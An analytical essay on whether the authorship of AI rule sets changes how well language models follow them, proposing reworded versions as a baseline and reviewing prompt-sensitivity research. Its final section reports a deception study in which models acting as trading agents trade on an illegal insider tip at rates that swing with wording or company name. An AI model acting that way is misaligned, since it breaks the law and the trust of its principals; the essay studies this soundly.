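# Paraphrase variance as a baseline for judging whether authorship changes how well AI systems follow rules

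## Asking whether the authors of a rule set affect how well an AI follows it

Companies that build AI systems write documents setting out how those systems should behave. Most of the systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a user's input. A *rule set* is any set of written instructions for how an AI system should behave that someone either places in the system's prompt or uses to train it. Some rule sets are a single line of company policy, but the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is more than eighty pages long.

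As rule sets for AI systems have become more influential, people have begun to argue over who should write them. Much of that argument is political and concerns whose values the systems carry. It also raises the narrower, empirical question of whether a system follows a rule set better because of who wrote it. This is hard to test because two documents by different authors almost never share their wording, and wording alone changes what language models do.

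### How rules reach a model

The simplest way to give a language model a rule is to put it in the prompt, the text the model processes before answering. Operators usually put standing instructions in a part of it called the system prompt. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) used a system prompt to set up each of twelve models as a purchasing assistant for a simulated company. The prompt included an instruction to watch costs and a state regulation that required purchases over $1,000 to go to vendors with ISO 14001 certification for environmental management. Certified vendors charged nearly twice as much as the others, so following the regulation conflicted with keeping costs down.

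A rule set can also shape the model itself through training. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model first revises its own answers against passages from the rule set and learns from the revised versions. A second stage rewards answers according to the rule set instead of the human ratings used in older methods. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of its January 2026 constitution, Claude models now also use the document to generate training material, such as sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

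A model trained like this can retain the document without having it in the prompt. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the text was used in training. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the official version exceeds 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

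An experimenter can reword a prompt in minutes, but testing a reworded training document means training a model on every version.

### Scoring adherence

The *adherence rate* is the share of test cases in which the system does what the rule set requires. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measure it in the usual way. They split the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 individual statements and had a language model write prompts to test each one, keeping twenty per statement, or 2,360 in all. The model under test answered every prompt. Another language model then read the statement, the prompt and the answer, and marked the answer as compliant or not. The adherence rate is the share of answers marked compliant.

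The *judge* is the person, simple program or, as here, language model that delivers the verdict. Some rules hardly need a judge. Okamoto and colleagues, for example, used a language model only to identify which vendor the assistant had recommended, and the certificate determined the rest of the verdict.

An adherence rate depends on the model, the test cases and the judge. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to draw out a range of good and bad answers, so a score of 80% on their test does not mean that a fifth of everyday answers break the rules. Under one OpenAI statement, models should help prevent imminent harm, but with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges applied this literally and failed models that explained how to perform CPR.

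Rhodes and Singer (2026) measured how much scores depend on the judge in *BMMS*, a suite of measures for compliance with any written policy. Two further judges re-scored answers that the models had already given. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone who ranks models, but the ranking of two rule sets might still change with the judge, particularly if the judge reads the rules in the same wording that the experiment is varying.

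### Who writes the rules

The *authorship process* is who wrote a rule set and how: a developer alone, members of the public, the AI system itself, or a mixture. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, trace the history of Claude's constitution, which has had several authorship processes in a few years. Researchers chose the first principles ad hoc for the 2022 experiment, and these totaled fewer than 350 words. For the 2023 version, Anthropic borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a list of rules from DeepMind. The 2026 version includes long arguments for its principles, and Askell, a philosopher, wrote most of it.

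AI systems contributed to that text. Anthropic's announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and "asking for input from prior iterations of Claude". *Claude's Constitution* itself (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and its acknowledgements credit the models with comments on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text. In the online edition, Anthropic also promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. All of this is consultation, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like a firmer promise that Anthropic will always ask Askell and the latest Claude Opus about any change, and will say so publicly if it overrides either.

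The wider public had no comparable part in the 2026 text, although Anthropic had earlier tested public input in Collective Constitutional AI. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, objects that the designers wrote the document unilaterally, without a public mandate or the consent of the system it binds. Beltoft and colleagues suggest a remedy for national AI models, using Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose and contest provisions, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide on them.

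### Why participation might improve adherence

The political case for participation does not imply that models will follow the rules better. Beltoft and colleagues base their argument on legitimacy, using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's principle that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. They assume that a model can learn to follow the resulting text, and leave tests with real training runs for later. Their evidence is a simulation of 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, in which fixed probabilities determine who proposes what and how each member votes. With half the seats reserved for developers, who were all assumed to be honest, the process held up until more than 55% of citizens were trying to push harmful provisions through. The simulation measures the quality of the document but does not test whether a language model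 follows it.

Two other arguments do bear on adherence. The first comes from research on why people obey the law. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people comply mainly because they regard the authority behind a law as legitimate, and only secondarily because they fear penalties. Okamoto and colleagues infer that the source of a rule should affect chatbots' compliance independently of its content. Language models learn from human writing, so they could plausibly reproduce the human pattern. But the experiments do not isolate the source. Okamoto and colleagues' "legitimacy test" varies the phrasing of a regulation that is backed by the same state throughout. They come closest to isolating the source when they compare a manager's waiver with a board policy on costs. The board policy reduced compliance more reliably, but the two instructions also differ in content.

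The second argument concerns endorsement. Askell and colleagues write that values merely imposed on us "seem likely to be brittle", while values we have examined and endorsed hold up better under pressure. They hope that Claude will come to see the constitution's values as its own. On this view, a system that helped write its rules might follow them more reliably. However, Askell and colleagues state an expectation, not a finding, and helping to write rules does not guarantee endorsing them. A model could endorse a document it had no part in writing, or draft text for one it would reject on reflection.

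Participation could also make adherence worse, because a committee might well produce rules that are fairer but harder to follow. Beltoft and colleagues want a constitution to include minority versions alongside the majority text wherever disagreement persists, and they acknowledge that too many contested provisions could make it less clear.

### Three routes from authorship to adherence

Suppose a jointly written rule set scores higher than a developer's own. The difference in authors could have led to the higher score in three ways.

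One is the content route, in which different authors require different things. Members of the public might drop a demanding rule or add an exception, and a model will do better on an easier document whoever wrote it. Rules vary a good deal in difficulty. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, most models outside OpenAI's GPT family did poorly on OpenAI's requirement that refusals be brief and free of preaching. Rhodes and Singer faced the same problem when they asked whether models follow their own vendor's rules better than a rival's. Once they subtracted the difficulty of each document, they could not distinguish the advantage from zero. An *authorship effect* is the part of a difference in adherence caused by the authorship process and not by what the rules require, so any difference due to the content route must be subtracted before measuring it.

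The wording route remains open even when two documents require exactly the same conduct. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compares writing styles for the policies that programmers leave in a file for AI coding assistants. With Claude Opus 5, compliance was 78.0% for direct instructions and 64.2% for conditional phrasing. That is a gap of nearly fourteen points from style. (Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference, at 77.2%.)

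Okamoto and colleagues found larger changes in compliance in some models. When they replaced a sentence saying what the regulation "requires" with a neutral statement that the state had enacted a regulation, Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 100% compliance to 60%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell only to 96%. They describe the content as constant, but the neutral sentence they quote omits the obligation to use certified vendors, so part of the drop may come from the change in content.

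Two drafts by the same person also differ in wording, so a gap in how well models follow two rule sets can arise from wording even when both have the same author. The gap would be an authorship effect if one writing process regularly produced phrasing that models follow better, but a single pair of documents cannot show whether it does.

The last route is attribution, where the system has information about who wrote the rules or has gone through training that included writing them. A prompt provides this information only if its text includes it, for instance in a line naming the authors. Training can provide it in more ways. Claude's constitution names Claude models as contributors, and Mowshowitz points out that public discussion of the constitution will enter future training data, so if Anthropic changes it, later models will learn of it. Tyler's theory and the endorsement argument both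 depend mainly on the attribution route. It is also the easiest route to isolate in a prompt, because an experimenter can change only the line about the authors and keep every word of the rules.

### A six-point gap

In a hypothetical example, a developer writes one rule set alone, and the developer's staff write another with members of the public and the AI system. Both sets are intended to have the same content. Researchers put each set in the prompt of the same model, run the same test cases, and have the same judge score the answers against one fixed statement of what the rules require. The developer's set scores 78% and the jointly written set scores 84%. The difficulty is telling whether the six-point gap is due to authorship.

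Gaps of this size arise easily. When Ahmed and colleagues had each company's model answer and judge the tests on that company's own rules, Anthropic scored 81.6% and OpenAI 75.9%. The scores differ by almost six points, but so do the model, the rules and the judge behind them. Small samples also produce such gaps. Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition 25 times and warn that the 95% confidence interval for a single result is roughly 20 points wide.

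The proposed experiment measures how large a gap wording alone can produce. Researchers reword the developer's rule set ten times, keeping the required conduct identical in every case, and score all ten versions on the same tests. Any spread in the scores then comes from wording and from the chance variation that appears even when the same text is tested twice. If several versions score as far from 78% as the jointly written set does, authorship isn't needed to explain the six-point gap. If all ten score within about a point of 78%, ordinary differences in wording are an unlikely explanation, and the jointly written set deserves a closer look.

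No study found so far has run this test for authorship. Rhodes and Singer designed a similar measure for wording, which restates each rule three times and compares the answers. They argue that a system which keeps a rule only under one phrasing "does not have the rule, it has the phrasing". They did not run the measure, because their fixed set of test questions varied the pressure on the model but not the wording. The evidence has to come from several kinds of related experiment, some on paraphrase, some on the style of policies, and a few on rule sets that different people wrote.

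## What counts as rewording a rule without changing its meaning

The experiment needs ten versions of the developer's rule set that all require the same conduct. If one version softens a duty or drops an exception, its score will reflect the change in content as well as wording, and the spread across versions will no longer measure the effect of wording alone.

### A definition based on cases

The usual definition of a paraphrase is too loose for this purpose. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) counts two texts, from phrases to whole documents, as paraphrases if they mean the same thing, however much their words and grammar differ. One of his examples pairs "Avoid procrastination" with "Stop postponing what you seek to do". These amount to the same advice in conversation, but when they are read as rules, the second applies only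 to people who already postpone things.

Rules allow a sharper test because they divide conduct into permitted and forbidden. Two texts are rewordings of each other if they permit and forbid the same test cases. A test case is a situation and a particular response to it, such as a request for toner and a recommendation to buy it from an uncertified vendor for $3,100. "Purchases over $1,000 must go to certified vendors" and "Only certified vendors may supply purchases over $1,000" permit and forbid the same cases. If an editor changes "over $1,000" to "of $1,000 or more" in one of them, only the edited text forbids buying from an uncertified vendor for exactly $1,000.

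Let V(R, s) be the verdict of rule text R on case s. R and R′ are rewordings of each other if V(R, s) = V(R′, s) for every s in a set of cases S. If S contains only the cases in the experiment, the change to the threshold counts as a rewording unless one of those cases is an order for exactly $1,000. This choice of S is enough for comparing adherence rates, which depend only on the cases tested. If S contains every conceivable case, no one can check the condition in full, and few pairs of long documents would meet it.

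Many rules also leave cases open. A rule against "harmful" advice does not settle whether an assistant may recommend a strict diet. The definition excludes only versions that outright conflict with the original, so a version that settles an open case still counts as a rewording. A stricter definition would require both texts to leave the same cases open.

### From punctuation to a full rewrite

The smallest rewordings change only layout and punctuation, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points. Replacing words with synonyms, such as "vendors" with "suppliers", changes a little more. A larger edit restructures the sentence, for example by turning an instruction into a condition, as some of the four policy styles in the AGENTS.md study do. An editor can also reorder the rules without changing any sentences. The largest rewording is a full rewrite, in which one person reduces the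 document to a list of requirements and another, who has never seen the original, writes a new text from the list.

Rewording at any of these grades can change the meaning. Indenting a bullet point can change which rules an exception applies to. Changing "the manager must approve refunds" to "refunds must be approved" omits who is responsible. Reordering is harmless only if position doesn't affect how the rules are interpreted, and a reader faced with two conflicting rules may well assume that the earlier one takes precedence. A full rewrite leaves out anything missing from the list of requirements, and that list depends on the judgment of whoever made it about which parts of the original were requirements.

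### Ways of checking equivalence

One approach is to generate only versions that are equivalent by design. A researcher writes a grammar, which is a set of permitted substitutions, and a program generates versions from it. FormatSpread, a tool for varying the layout of prompts, works this way. Nobody has to inspect the individual versions, but they are guaranteed to be equivalent only if every substitution in the grammar preserves meaning. A grammar that listed "requires" and "recommends" as interchangeable would produce hundreds of versions that differ in meaning.

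For freer rewording, researchers usually have a language model write the versions and then filter them. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe AUGMENT, a framework that does this with three checks. They built it for test questions about social bias and general knowledge, not rules, but the procedure would carry over. Given an instruction to make one type of change, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote up to five paraphrases of a sentence. The five types were changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style more formal, and rewriting in African American English.

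The instruction adherence check tests whether the paraphrase makes the requested change and no other. For prepositions, a program labels the parts of speech and confirms that the added and removed words are of the right kind. The semantic similarity check converts both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and requires a similarity score above 0.75. The realism check tests whether a person might plausibly write the sentence. It uses a language model to score how unexpected the wording is, and rejects a paraphrase that scores at least 2.5 times as high as the original, or twice as high for formal style.

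Chataigner and colleagues also had people judge 4,452 of the generated paraphrases, which shows how far to trust the automatic filter. Among the paraphrases that the filter accepted, the annotators judged 93% of the formal ones valid, 67% of the synonym ones, and only 43% of those that changed the voice. One accepted synonym paraphrase changed "interviewing an engineering candidate" to "discussing with an engineering hopeful".

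Rules would probably be even harder for a similarity score to judge. Wahle points out that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning but leaves almost every word in place. A rule's meaning often depends on small words like "not", "unless" and "may", which hardly affect the topic of a sentence. A score that mainly reflects shared topic and vocabulary could easily accept a rewording that drops an exception.

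Entailment is a more suitable relation. One rule entails another if every response that complies with the first also complies with the second. A ban on all purchases from uncertified vendors entails a ban on such purchases over $1,000, but not the reverse. Two texts that entail each other permit exactly the same responses, as the definition requires. The programs that test entailment were designed for statements of fact, so a researcher has to restate each rule as a claim about which responses comply. These programs also tend to compare sentences one at a time, although the meaning of a rule can depend on the rest of the document, such as a definition ten pages earlier. In Wahle's example, "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are equivalent only if the context has already established what kind of club it was.

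Human annotators can take the whole document into account, but they disagree with each other. Chataigner and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.76 and 0.92 for prepositions, depending on which model had written the paraphrases, but only 0.23 and 0.16 for synonyms. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, so the annotators disagreed about meaning less than these figures suggest. Some disputes were about meaning, such as whether "avoided a lot of work" is an acceptable paraphrase of "missed a lot of work". In a staff handbook, only "avoided" would imply that the employee was shirking.

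The most direct check is to apply both texts to the same cases, including borderline ones, and compare the verdicts. But judges disagree even about a single text. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five language models decide whether real chatbot answers complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. So a researcher who finds that a judge gives different verdicts under two wordings needs to know how often its verdicts change when the wording stays the same. A language model used as a judge may also react to a change of wording just as the tested model does, which would make the check circular.

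### Human judgments of revised rules

He and colleagues also provide a rare case in which people judged whether revised AI rules kept their meaning. The revisions were meant to make vague rules clearer. To measure vagueness, the researchers had one language model judge each answer twelve times, each time using a different strategy for interpreting the rules. Most of these strategies were adapted from the canons that American courts apply to statutes. If the model judges the answer compliant in a share p of the twelve readings, disagreement is the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split six to six.

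The researchers picked the five rules with the most disagreement and revised them in two ways. In the simpler method, a small language model saw a few contentious conversations and wrote ten candidate revisions per round, for up to ten rounds. The candidate with the least disagreement went on to the next round. The other method used reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for reducing disagreement and for changing few characters of the original. One variant trained a model on a single rule, and another trained a model on all five. Seven people then compared the revisions with the originals and scored whether the meaning had shifted substantially.

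The table shows the revisions that He and colleagues selected, with disagreement averaged over 5,000 conversations that played no part in the revision process.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
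| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For all five, most annotators saw no substantial shift in meaning. Annotators reported fewer shifts overall for the revisions produced by reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because that method penalizes long edits.

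The first pair nevertheless fails the definition. A chatbot that answers a request for a pasta recipe neither promotes torture nor discourages or opposes it. Read literally, the original rule forbids the answer and the revised rule permits it. He and colleagues mention this difference, although their discussion and their list of rules differ on which wording came first. The difference may also explain much of the fall in disagreement, since ordinary conversations rarely mention torture and a literal reader would fail most of them under the original. Three of the five revisions make this kind of change, replacing a duty to do something with a duty not to do its opposite. The annotators were looking for a "substantial" shift in the text, but a change that looks minor can reverse the verdict on thousands of cases.

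Low disagreement among readers also does not show that two texts are equivalent. Readers would agree on how to apply "always refuse" and on how to apply "never refuse", though the two rules are opposites. If readers split on a case under the original but agree under a revision, some of them must have changed their verdict. A large drop in disagreement therefore suggests that the revision has settled questions the original left open. The ten versions of the developer's rule set will inevitably settle a few, so it is sensible to leave out of the tests any case that careful readers of the original cannot agree on.

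### Hard cases

Whether "must" and "should" are equivalent depends on the document, so a single yes-or-no verdict won't cover every case. RFC 2119, a standard for internet engineers, defines "must" as an absolute requirement and "should" as allowing departures for good reasons. Under those definitions, the two words conflict whenever someone has a good reason to depart from the rule. In casual writing, though, "you should use a certified vendor" is often just a polite order. A researcher can treat the two words as equivalent only if the document makes clear that "should" permits no exceptions.

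"If you do X, do Y" and "never do X without Y" are equivalent in elementary logic, because each is broken only when you do X and don't do Y. They can still differ about timing. An assistant following "if you share a customer's data, notify the customer" could send the notice the next day, while "never share a customer's data without notifying the customer" suggests that the notice has to come first. Adding "beforehand" to both versions removes the difference.

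Adding a reason to a rule can change what readers think the rule covers, even though the reason requires nothing new. If the purchasing rule says that certification exists to reduce pollution, a reader might excuse a purchase from an uncertified vendor with an excellent environmental record. How much this matters depends on the reader. A study by He and colleagues compared narrow readings, which keep to the text of a rule, with broad readings, which follow its purpose. Without instructions on how to read, all five judge models leaned toward broad readings on average, though not for every rule. Judges like these are likely to give an added reason some weight.

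Adding an example can also change a rule's meaning. "Do not give medical advice, such as recommending a dose" makes it clear that recommending a dose is forbidden, which hardly anyone would have disputed. But a reader may also infer that the rule is about prescribing, and so become more willing to permit general tips on sleep. Under the definition, an added example preserves the rule's meaning only if the verdicts on all the other test cases stay the same.

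He et al. subtly changed the meaning of Anthropic's rules when preparing their own set of 56. Anthropic's originals told a model to choose whichever of two responses "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The adapted version says that a response must support and encourage these things. They call this a paraphrase, but it turns a comparison into an absolute standard. Two responses could both fail the adapted rule even though one of them would satisfy the original.

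In surveys, logically equivalent wordings can produce different answers. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg reported an experiment that asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 75% of the second would not allow them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and again found that more people chose "not allow" than "forbid". Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later proposed that people with weak views say no to both questions, because forbidding and allowing both sound like taking a stand.

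Respondents in these surveys said whether they wanted a rule, not what it required. Once a rule is in force, "the assistant is forbidden to discuss prices" and "the assistant is not allowed to discuss prices" rule out the same responses, so they count as rewordings under the definition. If a model follows one more reliably than the other, that difference is the kind of wording effect the experiment is designed to measure.

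### When a new verb changes the rule

Okamoto and colleagues included edits in their purchasing experiments that look like rewording but change the force of a rule. They varied the verb in the sentence about the regulation, using "requires", "mandates", "must use", "should use", "expects", "recommends" and "encourages". They also tested the neutral framing, which reports the regulation without saying what it requires, and a discretionary framing, which adds that the regulation is "not mandatory to follow" and mentions a general push toward certified suppliers.

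The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model recommended a certified vendor when the prompt mentioned no fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of ten or even twenty points may be chance.

| Model | Requires | Must use | Should use | Expects | Recommends | Encourages | Neutral framing | "Not mandatory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 0 |
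| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 64 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 96 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 64 | 68 | 94 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 84 | 50 | 81 | 25 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 57 | 77 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 80 | 72 | 78 | 76 | 84 | 72 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 78 | 78 | 71 | 12 |
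| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 46 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 48 | 32 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 81 | 54 | 58 | 50 | 36 | 43 | 17 | 7 |

"Requires", "mandates" and "must use" mean the same thing here, and ten of the twelve models complied in every trial under all three. Mistral and GLM were less consistent. GLM complied in 81% of trials under "requires" and 54% under each of the other two, but with so few trials this is weak evidence that the choice of synonym matters.

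"Recommends" and "encourages" change a requirement's meaning, because a recommendation permits purchases that a requirement forbids. Grok dropped from 100% under "expects" to 8% under "recommends". DeepSeek's decline at the same point was much milder, from 96% to 78%, although Okamoto and colleagues describe it as a collapse. Grok did better under the neutral framing, at 60%, than under either of these verbs. That is a reasonable reading of the prompts, since the neutral framing leaves open whether the regulation is binding, while "recommends" implies that it is not.

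Verb strength had no effect on GPT-OSS-120B, which complied in every trial, whichever of the seven verbs the prompt used and whether or not it mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues put Llama and Qwen in the same group, but without a fine, "encourages" lowered compliance to 80% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. GPT-OSS-120B did respond when the prompt said that the regulation was not mandatory. With no fine mentioned, it never chose a certified vendor, just as when the prompt contained no regulation, and with a small fine it chose one in 74% of trials. Scored against the original requirement, its adherence without a fine is 0%, even though it did nothing that its instructions prohibited.

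A researcher therefore cannot use the scores to determine which edits are rewordings. Based on GPT-OSS-120B's scores alone, "requires" and "encourages" would seem to mean the same thing. "Must use" and "should use" also look interchangeable for most models when there is no fine. But with a small fine in the prompt, Gemini averaged 33% across the three strongest verbs and 10% across "should use" and "expects". The researcher has to decide from the texts and the cases whether two wordings are equivalent, before seeing how the models behave.

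Some edits remain debatable even then. Okamoto and colleagues also changed the word for the financial consequence of breaking the regulation, keeping the amount the same. At the medium amount, Gemini complied in 64% of trials when the prompt used the word "fine" and 28% when it used "charge". Their neutral framing doesn't explicitly state that buying from an uncertified vendor is wrong, so the choice of word is one of the few clues to whether the payment is a punishment or just the price of an option. Swapping the two words would probably count as a rewording in a rule that already contains a clear prohibition, but here it may change whether there is a prohibition at all.

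### How strict the criterion should be

The experiment uses the rewordings to estimate a *null band*, the range of differences in adherence expected from changes in wording alone. Its width depends heavily on which edits the researcher accepts as rewordings. If the researcher accepts all seven verbs and tests Grok without a fine, the scores run from 0% to 100%, and no difference between two rule sets could fall outside the band. If the researcher accepts only "requires", "mandates" and "must use", all three versions score 100% and the band has no width, so even a small difference between two authors' documents would look remarkable.

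Loose criteria therefore let in real changes of meaning, which widen the band and can hide an authorship effect. If the criteria are so strict that mostly trivial edits pass, ordinary differences in phrasing can look like an effect of authorship. Automatic filters may add to this second problem. AUGMENT, for example, keeps the original sentence when none of its candidates passes. Changes of voice often failed, and the annotators found no valid paraphrase for 40% of the sentences that GPT-4o tried to convert. A rule reworded this way could stay largely unchanged, which would pull the estimated spread toward zero.

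No single level of strictness avoids both errors, so it makes sense to calculate the band twice. The narrow band would include only versions that every checker accepts, and the wide band would add the disputed versions. If the six-point gap between the developer's rule set and the jointly written one lies outside even the wide band, rewording doesn't account for it under either definition of a paraphrase. If the gap lies inside the narrow band, wording alone is enough to explain it. If it lies outside the narrow band but inside the wide one, the result depends on the disputed versions, and the researcher should publish them so that readers can judge whether they changed the rules' meaning.

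## How far formatting and paraphrase alone move model behaviour

Using rewordings as a baseline comes from research on prompt sensitivity, which is how much a language model's answers change after edits to the prompt that should not matter. Most of this research uses exam questions and dilemmas instead of rule sets. Researchers have tested edits from a missing colon to a full rewrite and measured effects from almost nothing to nearly 90 percentage points.

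### Layout and the FormatSpread experiments

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread to test whether a model's accuracy stays about the same when the prompt layout changes. Researchers used to assume it did and report accuracy under a single layout. The study's prompts consist of an instruction, one or five solved examples, and a new case to solve. FormatSpread's grammar treats each example as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The program can change the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering (for instance, from A and B to I and II), but not the words of the descriptor.

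If m(pᵢ) is a model's accuracy under layout pᵢ, the *spread* is the best score minus the worst:

spread = max m(pᵢ) − min m(pᵢ)

Three layouts that score 70%, 74% and 81% therefore have a spread of 11 points.

Testing hundreds of layouts on every case would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, a method for allocating a limited number of tests. The program keeps a probability distribution over each layout's possible accuracy. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of cases, and updates that layout's distribution with the results. Poor layouts soon stop being picked, but a layout with few tests can still draw a high value. The program uses half the tests to find the best layout and half to find the worst, picking the lowest draw instead. In a trial with 320 layouts and 51,200 evaluations,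 this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the tests evenly came within 4.

In the main experiment, Sclar and colleagues tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, using the open models LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the spread for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76. On a task of sorting short passages by type of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In a wider search over 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. Spread is a poor choice for the null band because it depends only on the two most extreme layouts and tends to grow as researchers try more of them.

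Layout also affected which model scored higher. The lead switched between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B about 14% of the time, with one model ahead by at least two points under one layout and behind by at least two under another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 cases. Such significance tests account only for the choice of test cases, so a six-point gap between two rule sets could easily be significant and still reverse under a different wording.

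The effects hardly carried over from one model to another. When one layout beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the better layout was the same in only 61% of pairs. How well a layout works seems to depend on the model, so a researcher who tests ten rewordings on one model learns very little about which will do well on another.

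Small layout changes also did not add up predictably. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three layouts, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy moved steadily up or down along the chain. It did about a third of the time, which is what random order would produce. The effect of a few minor edits to a prompt is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a larger rewrite.

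### Changing words and changing sentence structure

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarizes two large tests of paraphrase from 2024. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues compared 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Bowen Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

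Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models separately on two kinds of paraphrase. For the lexical version, a language model replaced words in the test questions with synonyms. For the syntactic version, it kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example by switching between active and passive voice. The table shows the average drop in score on three tests.

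| Test | What the model does | Scale | Drop with synonyms | Drop with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice exam questions | 0–100 | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | Finds answers in Wikipedia passages | 0–100 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Answers questions about clinical cases, scored against medical guidelines | 0–50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar, but their own example suggests another explanation for part of the MMLU drop. In a question about which theory Abraham Maslow proposed, the lexical version changes the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although the instructions called for keeping technical terms. The new phrase is not the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the answer might also hesitate.

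This is the problem that *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) raises about much of the field: if people could reasonably read two paraphrases differently, different answers don't show that a model has failed. The pattern of the MMLU results fits this worry. Nineteen of the 23 models lost between 7 and about 10 points, and their ranking barely changed. Sclar and colleagues found that layout affects each model differently, so a nearly uniform drop suggests that the questions themselves became harder. (It could also mean that all the models had seen the original questions in training.)

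The AMEGA results are closer to rule-following because the score measures adherence to guidelines. The average drops are 2.5% and 1.1% of the 50-point scale, and the drop with synonyms was statistically significant for only nine of the 23 models. But the rewording changed the clinical question, while the guidelines used for scoring stayed the same.

### Dilemmas and misconduct

A capable model will usually give the correct answer to an exam question however the question is worded. Its choices about conduct might be less stable, particularly when there are reasons to act either way.

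The largest effect comes from a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues designed in their research on deception. A language model works as a trading agent for a company in financial trouble, receives an illegal tip about a merger, and can trade on it or ignore it. Other researchers later wrote 36 variations and ran each 300 times on seven models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate of insider trading was 88.7 percentage points higher in the version with the most than in the version with the least. DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip in every trial.

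Some of the full rewrites are not strictly equivalent to the original. The original tip comes from "a reliable source" and concerns a merger, while in one rewrite it comes from "a contact" and concerns an acquisition that the company will announce "tomorrow". The rewrite makes the tip less reliable and adds a deadline, so the temptation to trade is slightly different. The effect of the company's name is harder to attribute to such differences in meaning. Llama traded illegally in 43% of trials when its employer was Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was Phoenix Asset Management.

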